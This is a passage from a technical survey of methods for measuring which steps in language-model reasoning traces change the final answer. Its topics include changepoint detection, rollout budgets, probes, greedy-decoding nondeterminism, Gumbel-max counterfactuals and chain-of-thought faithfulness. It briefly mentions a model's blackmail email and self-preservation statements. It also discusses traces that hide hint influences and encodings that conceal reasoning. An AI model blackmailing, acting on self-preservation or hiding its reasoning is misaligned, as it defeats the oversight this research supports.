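Suppose the success rate is exactly 50 percent for ten prefixes and then 60 percent for ten more. Adding a boundary lowers the loss by about 5.1, which is less than a penalty of 6, so PELT does not add it. With 25 prefixes on each side, the boundary lowers the loss by about 12.6, and PELT adds it. Du and colleagues' simulations with random noise showed the same pattern. PELT detected a jump of 0.10 in 54 percent of simulations with ten prefixes on each side and 96 percent with 25. They chose the smallest penalty that produced a false boundary in at most 2 percent of simulated flat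 traces.

PELT found 17,310 boundaries in the self-advantage data. Of these, 10,061 passed the test for size, and only 7,563 passed all the later stages.

The method was also compared on simulated traces with separate tests, each of which checked whether one step had changed the success rate by more than ten percentage points.

| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.20 | Finds a jump of 0.30 | Flat traces with a false finding |
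|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoints | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | Under 0.04% |
| Separate tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Separate tests, corrected | At most 1.3% | At most 4.8% | At most 33% | At most 0.2% |

These simulated traces were flat apart from sudden jumps, as the changepoint method assumes, so the evidence from real traces is more persuasive. Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 rollouts from each prefix into two halves, selected steps using the first half, and checked them using the second. Between 97 and 99 percent of the steps selected by changepoints met the same standard in the second half, compared with 10 to 36 percent of those selected by separate tests.

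Changepoint estimates of effect size shrank only slightly in the second half, to between 93 and 98 percent of their original size. Estimates from separate tests shrank to between 15 and 59 percent, and the direction of the effect agreed in only 51 to 69 percent of cases. This shrinkage is a general risk when selecting the largest of many noisy estimates, because a step is more likely to be selected if chance has exaggerated its effect. Measuring the selected steps again with fresh rollouts removes the exaggeration.

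### When the change is gradual

When the success rate climbs or falls over several steps, the changepoint method often credits the whole change to one of them. In simulations, it labelled a single step as consequential in 81 percent of traces when the change was spread evenly over five steps, and in 67 percent when it was spread over ten. The high replication rate doesn't rule out this error. The success rate differs before and after the change, so a second half of the rollouts will also show a difference, even though several steps contributed to it.

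Du and colleagues looked for staircase patterns, runs of small changes in the same direction, and found them in 4 to 13 percent of traces for self-advantage, with the highest figure for the model with thinking on. Many of the gradual climbs behind that model's wrong answers may consist of several distinct jumps, which the method can handle. Even so, labels for individual steps in thinking traces deserve extra caution.

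The method also misses changes that last only one step, because every segment must contain at least two prefixes. Such changes were far rarer than consequential steps.

Xiong and colleagues handle gradual change by measuring the total drop in success rate since the start of the solution. They label the first step at which the rate has clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting value, and run extra rollouts on steps close to that threshold. The total drop is much easier to detect than the change at a single step. But in a steady decline, the labelled step is only the first to cross the threshold, and the step before it may have lowered the success rate just as much.

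The labels are still useful for training. Xiong and colleagues trained models to reject their own bad steps and try again, using the labels, comparisons between alternative steps from the same prefix, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, and the models used 21 to 40 percent more tokens.

### Smoothing between forking points

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues measured sampling noise by splitting large sets of rollouts into separate groups and comparing the groups' answer distributions for the same prefix. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' probabilities. If rollouts are independent, noise should fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of rollouts, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49, so halving the noise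 takes about four times as many rollouts.

They then tried to get the same precision from fewer rollouts. Like Du and colleagues, they used PELT to divide the text at sharp changes, but they allowed the distribution to drift within a segment. They estimated it at each position by averaging the counts from nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight. They chose the amount of smoothing by testing how well the estimates predicted held-out rollouts.

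The benefit of smoothing depends on the initial number of rollouts. The table shows how many times larger an unsmoothed sample would have to be to match the smoothed estimate. The first two rows are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the last is for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Where the rollouts start | 5 rollouts | 30 rollouts | 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth token | 5.0× | 3.3× | 1.0× |
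| Every token | 22.1× | 7.3× | 1.6× |
| Every sentence | 4.9× | 3.1× | 1.1× |

Smoothing reduces noise by using estimates from neighbouring positions, but it introduces a small error wherever their true values differ. With 100 rollouts, little noise remains, so smoothing gives almost no gain.

Smoothing did not improve accuracy at the largest forks, which matter most for finding important steps. In the 21 questions with changes of at least 0.20 between neighbouring positions, the smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate near the forks than the raw data. The 90 percent uncertainty intervals were also much too narrow. They contained the true value only 48 to 64 percent of the time, and Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them. All the tests used multiple-choice questions with fairly short rollouts, so the gains may be different for long mathematical traces.

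Sampling at fewer positions also saves compute, but it can miss a fork. With 30 rollouts, widening the gap between sampled positions from 4 to 16 tokens raised the error near forks from 0.067 to 0.159.

(They also found a trap in ruptures, a widely used changepoint library. If a user supplies a custom cost function in the wrong format, the program silently uses a different one and still returns plausible boundaries. The number of segments changed considerably, although in their own tests the substitute cost made little difference to the final smoothed estimates.)

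### More traces or more rollouts per trace

A researcher needs many rollouts at a step to tell whether it mattered in one trace. To tell whether plans usually matter more than calculations, the researcher needs many traces, because the effect of a plan varies between traces and more rollouts from the same trace cannot average out that variation.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, work out this trade-off for repeated answers to a set of prompts. The same arithmetic applies to a set of independent traces. Let each trace supply one step, measured with $n$ pairs of rollouts, one with the step and one without it. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the true effect between traces and $\sigma_W^2$ is the noise variance of one pair, the average effect over $Q$ traces has a variance of

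$$\frac{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/n}{Q} = \frac{n\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}{N}$$

where $N = Qn$ is the total number of pairs. For a fixed $N$, the variance is smallest when $n$ is 1. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, that success rates are near 50 percent, and that the budget is 2,000 pairs:

| Traces | Pairs per trace | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
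| 20 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

Traces are not free, however. A researcher has to generate each one, divide it into steps and label them. If this costs $c_t$ per trace and a pair of rollouts costs $c_r$, the best number of pairs is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

In the example, this is about 5 if a trace takes as much compute as one pair and about 15 if it takes ten times as much, both far below 100.

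Sampling so few rollouts per step works only for quantities whose errors cancel when averaged, such as the average advantage. Divergence estimates are biased upward, and averaging over more traces doesn't remove the bias, so the filtered divergences that Bogdan and colleagues calculate need large batches of rollouts. Counting the steps above a threshold, as Du and colleagues do, also requires a good estimate for each step. Bogdan and colleagues' 20 traces come from only ten problems, so if effects are similar within a problem, they have fewer than 20 independent observations for comparing types of step.

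Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled answers from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested whether the answer it had favoured in a pilot sample accounted for more than half of its later answers. On AIME problems, the favoured answer's share averaged less than half, yet 24 percent of individual prompts passed the test, so a result from one prompt can be misleading about the model's usual behaviour. They calculate that unlimited rollouts from one prompt would give no more information about the average than one rollout from each of about two prompts. That figure is for agreement between answers and could be very different for step effects, but a large effect for a sentence in one trace is similarly weak evidence about sentences of its kind.

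Within a trace, some prefixes need more rollouts than others. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes an adaptive search that uses about 20 rollouts for a step with an estimated success rate between 40 and 60 percent, and about 7 when the rate is below 20 or above 80 percent. Other methods use 16 for every step. The variance formula implies a similar ratio, since a prefix with a 50 percent success rate needs about 2.8 times as many rollouts as one with a 10 percent rate for the same standard error.

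### Predicting importance without rollouts

A probe trained on traces whose step importance researchers have already measured can estimate importance in a new trace without rollouts, using only the activations from a single pass. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes can predict resampling-based importance reliably, with many orders of magnitude less compute than resampling.

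The paper also suggests that the probe's success shows that importance scores reflect the model's computation rather than an artefact of how researchers measure them. That doesn't quite follow, because a probe can learn to predict an artefact too. A model's activations contain information about how predictable its next sentence is. Predictability affects how many replacements survive the meaning filter, and therefore how much noise inflates the divergence. A probe could score well partly by predicting this inflation.

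Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on deletion results, and the probes were right at least 80 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60 percent of the time when it read the same steps in context, and guessing would score 50 percent. The probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when their input left out everything before the step. A step's position, length and other features of its wording explained much less than the activations did.

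A probe that used a different model's activations worked about as well. A model must therefore be able to recover much of the information by processing the text, even though models do badly when prompted to judge the steps. The labels come from deleting steps, so the probe may miss steps that would change the outcome if the model wrote something else in their place.

Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model has settled on its answer. On MATH problems, the probe signalled at the commitment boundary or within two steps after it in 92 percent of traces from gpt-oss-20b, 98 percent from Qwen3-14B and 62 percent from a Gemma 4 model. It signalled exactly at the boundary in only 4 to 27 percent of traces. This is precise enough to stop a model early, but not to identify which sentence made the difference. The probe also tends to miss the value of plans, because its training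 labels came from forced answers, which tend to miss it too.

Any probe for step importance needs a test that compares steps within the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* examines a related claim, that activations from the first few tokens of a trace predict whether it will succeed. Such probes are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe that read only the first four tokens scored 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, because it had learned to recognise easy problems. An importance probe could similarly score well by recognising hard problems, since consequential steps are more common in them.

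Predictions that take little compute could still help researchers decide which steps to resample. Du and colleagues' stronger trained judges ranked the steps in answers from the smallest model tested. In wrong answers, 55 to 60 percent of the steps ranked in the top half percent were consequential, compared with only about 2 percent of all steps. In right answers, 8 to 16 percent of the top-ranked steps were consequential, so a researcher who resampled only those steps would use most of the rollouts on steps that made no clear difference.

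## Greedy decoding, random seeds and the counterfactual for a single run

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prefix has only one continuation. A researcher therefore needs just one run with a step and one without it, and the comparison has no sampling noise. However, the difference between these two runs is not the same quantity as the average difference between sampled rollouts.

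Suppose that the next token is x, y or z and that it settles the answer. An edit to an earlier step changes the probabilities:

| Next token | Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Wrong | 40% | 30% |
| y | Right | 30% | 35% |
| z | Right | 30% | 35% |

Sampled rollouts succeed 60 percent of the time before the edit and 70 percent after it, an effect of 0.10. Greedy decoding picks x, which is wrong, before the edit and y, which is right, after it. Although y ties with z, z is also right, so the tie doesn't affect the result. The greedy success rate rises from 0 to 1, an effect ten times as large as the sampled one.

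Greedy decoding can also miss a large effect. If an edit lowered the probability of x from 90 to 41 percent and y and z shared the rest, the sampled success rate would rise from 10 to 59 percent. The most probable token would still be x, so the greedy answer would stay wrong.

The greedy effect is the right one to measure for a model that people run at temperature zero. For a model that samples, it can be misleading even about the most common answer. In the first example, the greedy answer is wrong before the edit, although most rollouts are right. The same mismatch occurred with the film question that Bigelow and colleagues tested, where the greedy response named the wrong actress but the right one was the most common answer among rollouts from the start.

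Greedy decoding also violates positivity for every alternative step. The model writes the same step each time it continues from a prefix, so resampling never produces a different step for comparison. In the formula $A = (1-p)\times\text{contrast}$, $p$ is 1, so every step the model writes has an advantage of zero. Any different step that a researcher inserts is off-policy.

### Temperature and top-p as part of the estimand

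Between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling lies a whole range of temperatures, each with its own effect. If the percentages in the first table apply at a temperature of 1, changing the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

| Temperature | Success before the edit | Success after the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
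| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The effect also depends on top-p. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, the program keeps all three tokens and the effect is still 0.10. With a top-p of 0.5, it keeps x and one of the correct tokens before the edit, but only the two correct tokens, y and z, after it. Success rises from 43 to 100 percent, an effect of 0.57.

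Each value in the table describes a different way of running the model, so none is more correct than the others. A study that reports a step's effect without the sampling settings therefore leaves out part of the effect's definition.

Published sampling settings differ enough to matter in an example like this one. Macar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, Bogdan and colleagues at 0.6, and Du and colleagues at 1.0, all with the same top-p. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues generated the original response greedily and sampled its continuations at 1.0, so they measured sampled effects along a path that the model might rarely follow when it samples.

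Bogdan and colleagues and Macar and colleagues each used one temperature setting throughout, so their experiments don't show whether a ranking of steps at 0.6 would still hold at 1.0. A simple test would be to resample the same traces at several temperatures and compare the rankings, though this would take a lot of compute. Until someone does this, temperature remains a possible reason for disagreements between studies, such as the one over whether plans matter more than other steps.

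### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

In practice, greedy decoding often doesn't produce the same continuation every time from the same prefix. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

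The order of addition depends partly on other people's requests, because a server usually processes several prompts in a batch, and the batch size can change how the program divides up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* reports an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give one user different results as the batch changes. These differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. In one pair of greedy runs from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent on one system, and "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent on another.

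After such a reversal, the two runs continue from different text. Yuan and colleagues ran four models greedily on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations in bfloat16. The standard deviation of its response length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. In a 32-bit format, both standard deviations were zero. For models that don't write long reasoning, accuracy varied by under 2 points.

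In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, then compared its top token at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in a more precise 16-bit format, and at none in 32-bit. In a similar 16-bit run, all 62 changes occurred at the 4 percent of positions where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart.

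The same rounding errors recur when a run is repeated, so repeating a run is a poor test for them. In the same experiments, running a text alone twice always gave identical results. Batching made no difference for 512-token texts at any batch size tested. For 384-token texts, it changed about half of the score gaps in batches of 8 or 16 but none in a batch of 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for one prompt to Qwen3-8B. The output in a batch of eight differed from token 58 onwards from the output when the prompt was run alone, but the outputs in three larger batches were identical to the output from the prompt alone.

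This matters for experiments that edit a step and rerun the model greedily, because a changed answer may come from the edit or from a different batch. Even on the same machine, a replacement step of a different length changes the shape of the calculation. A useful control is to rerun the unedited trace in several batch sizes and count how often its answer changes. Using 32-bit arithmetic mostly removes the problem, but according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty it takes roughly twice the memory and compute.

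Sampled rollouts are less sensitive to numerical error than greedy ones, because a small error shifts a token's probability slightly instead of reversing the choice. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs when compute allows, and using 32-bit arithmetic when relying on a single greedy run. For a step experiment, it also makes sense to run both conditions on the same hardware and in the same number format, so that any remaining error affects them equally.

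### Would this run have ended differently?

Greedy decoding also lets a researcher say whether changing a step would have changed the answer in a particular run, because each prefix has only one continuation. Sampled rollouts give only the average effect of the change.

Suppose that a model succeeds 60 percent of the time with a step and 50 percent without it. The average effect is 0.10, but many different patterns of individual runs fit these rates:

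| What would happen in a run | Fewest changes | Unrelated outcomes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with or without the step | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Right only with the step | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Right only without the step | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong with or without the step | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Removing the step could therefore turn anywhere from 10 to 50 percent of runs from right to wrong. This share is called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a run that had the step and succeeded, the chance that it would have failed without the step is between 17 and 83 percent.

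More rollouts do not narrow this range, because every column of the table has the same success rates.

For most research on reasoning, the average effect across runs is enough. A single run matters when someone investigates a particular event, such as one blackmail email, and wants to know whether the model would have sent it without a certain sentence. To answer that, they have to define "the same run" with different text, and the natural choice is a run with the same random numbers.

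### The Gumbel-max construction

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed this idea for medicine. They wanted to find individual patients whose outcomes would probably have differed under another treatment policy, so that doctors could review those cases. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* applies the same construction to text. At each position, the program gives every token $t$ a random bonus $U_t$ and picks the token with the highest total:

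$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,\{\log p_t + U_t\}, \qquad U_t = -\log(-\log u_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability and each $u_t$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the program picks each token with exactly its own probability. To find the counterfactual, the researcher changes the text, runs the model to get new probabilities, and reuses the old bonuses.

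Here is one set of bonuses for the example with tokens x, y and z:

| Token | Bonus | Log probability before | Total before | Log probability after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | −0.92 | **−0.42** | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| y | 0.70 | −1.20 | −0.50 | −1.05 | **−0.35** |
| z | −0.30 | −1.20 | −1.50 | −1.05 | −1.35 |

With these bonuses, x wins before the edit and y wins after it, so the edit would have changed this run from wrong to right. Over all possible bonuses, 10 percent of runs change from wrong to right and none change the other way. Since 40 percent of runs originally took x, the edit has a one in four chance of correcting such a run.

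The changes go in only one direction because of a property called counterfactual stability. The program replaces the original token with another only if the other token's probability has risen relative to the original's. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two possible outcomes.

Starting a new run with the same seed does not have this effect, because a seed fixes a sequence of random numbers and the original run had already used some of them on the tokens before the edit. The program needs to save the state of its random number generator at every position and restore the one for the point where the new run starts generating.

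*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw plausible bonuses for an existing text when nobody saved the seed. At each position, the method draws a total (the model's score plus the random bonus) for the token that appears in the text, then draws lower totals for all the other tokens. It then subtracts the model's scores to recover the bonuses. Many sets of bonuses could have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of counterfactual texts rather than one.

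### Why the construction is an assumption

Other sampling methods leave each token's probability unchanged but imply different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities change from 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent to 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent. If outcome 2 occurred originally, what would have happened under the new probabilities?

One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals whose lengths match the probabilities, draws one number, and picks the interval it falls in. Listing the outcomes in a different order moves the intervals:

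| Sampling method | What would have happened instead of outcome 2 |
|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Outcome 3, always |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Outcome 4, always |
| Gumbel-max | Outcome 2 in about 77% of cases, outcome 4 in about 23% |

The first row is odd because outcome 3 became less likely and outcome 2 did not. Counterfactual stability rules this out, which is a reason to prefer Gumbel-max. But no experiment on the outcomes could show which method is right, because all three produce identical probabilities before and after the change. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice partly on the grounds that psychologists have long used similar models of how people choose. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* acknowledges that stability may not suit every application and that top-p sampling can break it.

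Language models differ from patients because their randomness comes from a program that anyone with access can inspect. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a version of Gumbel-max. If that sampler produced a run and someone saved its random numbers, it is a matter of fact what the model would have written with the same numbers if a reasoning step had been different.

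But that fact depends partly on the sampler. Replacing it with an interval method would leave the model's probabilities and every average effect unchanged, but could change the conclusion about a particular run. A claim that a sentence caused one blackmail email would then depend on a software detail unrelated to the model's reasoning. It is safer to report the limits alongside the Gumbel-max answer, and to treat that answer as one reasonable choice within them.

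### Precision from shared random numbers

Shared random numbers are also useful for estimating the average effect, and this use needs no assumption about counterfactuals. Sharing them only changes how the runs are paired. Each side of the comparison still samples from the right probabilities, so the difference in success rates stays unbiased.

Suppose that each pair has one run with the step and one without it. Subtracting their scores gives 1, 0 or −1. The variance of this difference is the share of pairs with different outcomes minus the square of the average effect. For the success rates of 60 and 50 percent, this gives:

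| Pairing | Pairs with different outcomes | Variance per pair | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 10% | 0.09 | 36 |
| Independent | 50% | 0.49 | 196 |
| Most changes | 90% | 0.89 | 356 |

In the best case, shared random numbers cut the number of pairs by more than four fifths. Corvelo Benz and colleagues state that, in general, sharing lowers the variance by twice the covariance between the two scores. In this example, the fraction of pairs saved almost equals the correlation between the scores, so a correlation of 0.8 saves about 80 percent and a correlation of 0.1 saves about 10 percent. A negative correlation would make the estimate less precise than independent sampling would.

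Some results depend on how runs are paired as well as on the averages. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions, ranking the models by how often each beats the others. The third model ranks highest with independent random numbers, and the first ranks highest with shared ones. Ranking steps by the fraction of runs they rescue could be unstable in the same way, but ranking them by average effect is not.

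### What remains once texts diverge

The best case in the table requires the two runs to stay closely matched until they reach an answer. With a single token and two possible answers, Gumbel-max guarantees this. But a reasoning trace has thousands of tokens, and once one differs between the runs, the model calculates all later probabilities from different text.

A story in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* shows how this happens. A model wrote about Captain Lyra, who searches for an island that grants a wish. The researchers changed the name to Maeve and let the model continue from the end of the first sentence. With fresh random numbers, the new story departed from the original within a few words. With the original random numbers, it repeated the next sentence and part of the one after before diverging. Even then, the story ended differently, and the ending is the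 part that matters in a step experiment. Lyra ends in tears, having lost everyone she loved, while Maeve is reunited with a lost lover.

In a larger test in the same paper, researchers replaced one token in each of 2,000 responses, twice per response. Continuations with shared random numbers were on average closer to the original wording than continuations with fresh ones, including with top-p sampling, but similar wording does not guarantee the same answer. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small differences add up quickly even in continuations of at most 25 tokens. After they edited a model's knowledge of where the Louvre is, its counterfactual versions of unrelated sentences differed from the originals by 10 to 15 percent on their measure of edit distance.

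The bonuses are also tied to token positions, so if a replacement step is ten tokens longer than the original, the bonuses for the middle of one sentence apply to the start of another. Restarting the shared bonuses at the first token after the step would realign the texts, but only until one run phrased something at greater length. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token that originally appeared. This helps keep the texts together while they match, but once they diverge, it favours a word that may no longer fit.

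The best evidence on how much sharing random numbers improves precision comes from comparing models, not steps. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave pairs of models the same questions and the same random numbers. On multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, this cut the number of samples needed by 40 percent for two Llama models of different sizes, and by up to 75 percent for very similar models. Very different models gained essentially nothing. Among eight Qwen models, about 61 percent of pairs needed at least 10 percent fewer samples on school-level word problems, where the models gave only a number, compared with 32 percent on programming problems, where they wrote code.

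The gains are therefore largest for short answers, where researchers need them least. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that when the answer is a single token, a researcher can read its probability directly instead of sampling. Long traces would benefit most from extra precision but probably keep less of the correlation. Steps near the end of a trace, or steps that change little of what follows, may be exceptions because the two runs have less opportunity to diverge.

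Trying shared random numbers adds almost no compute, since each run takes as long as before. A researcher could generate a few dozen pairs, measure the correlation between the paired scores, and go back to independent sampling if the correlation is close to zero.

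## What step effects show about faithfulness

The question of whether a trace is faithful can mean three different things:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The text of a step changes the answer | Replace the step and compare the answers |
| The step describes the computation behind the answer | Compare the text with what the model computes internally |
| The trace mentions every influence on the answer | Add a known influence and look for it in the trace |

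Measuring a step's effect directly tests only whether its text changes the answer. Researchers often also treat the effect as evidence of whether the step accurately describes the model's computation. This inference can be wrong, because an accurate step may have no effect, and a step with a large effect may describe nothing that happened inside the model.

### Why a step can have no effect

When resampling shows that a step made no difference, there are at least three possible reasons. In this invented example, a researcher also measures what happens when the step's content never appears anywhere in the trace:

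| Why the step has no effect | Chance of the answer before the step | Chance after the step | Chance if the content never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was already settled | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| The model would write the content anyway | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| The text is idle | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Ordinary resampling supplies only the two middle columns. They are enough to recognise a settled answer, but not to distinguish idle text from content the model would write again a few lines later. Two of the reasons can also combine. In the logical expression Du and colleagues imagine, for example, the answer may be settled only because the model is certain to write out the calculation.

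A step that has little effect on the outcome can still be true. In the résumé traces that Macar and colleagues studied, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, yet it stated the decision correctly. Similarly, the small effect of self-preservation statements on blackmail does not show that the statements were false.

### Why a large effect does not make a step a true report

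In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down what they need to continue, perhaps in private shorthand, and leave out most of the thinking in between. A language model is in a similar position, because only the tokens carry information from one round of computation to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore regard reasoning tokens as stored state rather than as an explanation.

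Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A program that writes down each number needs the 14 to calculate the 42, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. A second program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. Changing the fifth number has the same effect on both programs:

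| Program | Numbers written | Answer | Answer if the fifth number is one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 | 42 | 44 |
| Shifted | 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 | 42 | 44 |

A reader would understand the first list and misread the second, and no measurement of step effects would reveal the difference.

This argument shows only that such codes are possible. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to write things that mean what they appear to mean. Lanham and colleagues also found that rewording the early sentences of a trace barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

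Experiments that insert text into a model's reasoning give a more direct example of a step influencing the answer without the model's output mentioning it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one item, such as Einstein, that almost always appeared in the answers. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out at the start of the model's reasoning. For Einstein, the extreme version was that he was human and "I HATE HUMAN", and the plausible version was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

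| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

These are some of the largest effects in any experiment on reasoning text. But the researchers wrote the inserted sentence, so it can't be a report of how the model arrived at its list, even though it influenced the text that followed.

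Hao and colleagues then asked each model why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason as their explanation in 1.0 to 17.9 percent of replies when it was extreme, and in 14.2 percent (Qwen3-8B) to 70.9 percent (Qwen3-235B) when it was plausible. The other replies gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

Some of these rates may be too low. The models were asked 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of runs with an inserted reason, so they apparently had to explain an omission even when they had listed the item. If so, counting only the runs that omitted the item would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35.3 percent to as much as 63 percent. Its rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7 percent.

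### Influences that the trace leaves out

The inserted reason was visible in the trace. More often, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint in its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such tests in 2025. According to Du and colleagues, Chen's team found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it, and took this as evidence that traces are unfaithful.

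Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it must omit some of it. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In at least 80 percent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the trace did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the same traces.

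One test replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis. This changed the answer more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, and 60 percent in one. Another test altered the model's weights so that it unlearned one reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

Zaman and Srivastava count these traces as faithful, but the ellipsis test measures something different from the hint test. If deleting the trace changes the answer, the text influenced the answer, though it may still have left out the main reason for it.

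They also sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with a professor's hint, this chance was close to 90 percent with 16 traces. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the first result as a sign of incompleteness, since the model can mention the hint and often just doesn't. However, the chance rises with $k$ whenever mentions are possible at all. If every trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 traces would be

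$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A person who reads one trace would then still miss the hint 87 percent of the time.

The measured rate also depends on how and where researchers check for a mention of the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which compares several families of models, one automated judge classed 69.7 percent of cases as faithful and another method classed 82.6 percent. The gap was widest for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers.

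### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

A hint that the trace doesn't mention could still affect the answer through the trace's text, or it could bypass the text. Macar and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and multiple-choice exam questions. They added hints that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points.

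For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its first sentence to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

The model had never seen the hint, but it gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace. The text alone was therefore enough to carry the bias. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Zaman and Srivastava likewise found that hints the model never mentioned influenced its answers partly through the trace.

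The hint affects the sentences, which affect the answer. Statisticians call this mediation. The simplest case has one mediator, such as a single test result between a drug and an outcome. A trace has a series of mediators, because the hint can influence the first sentence, then the second both directly and through the first, and so on.

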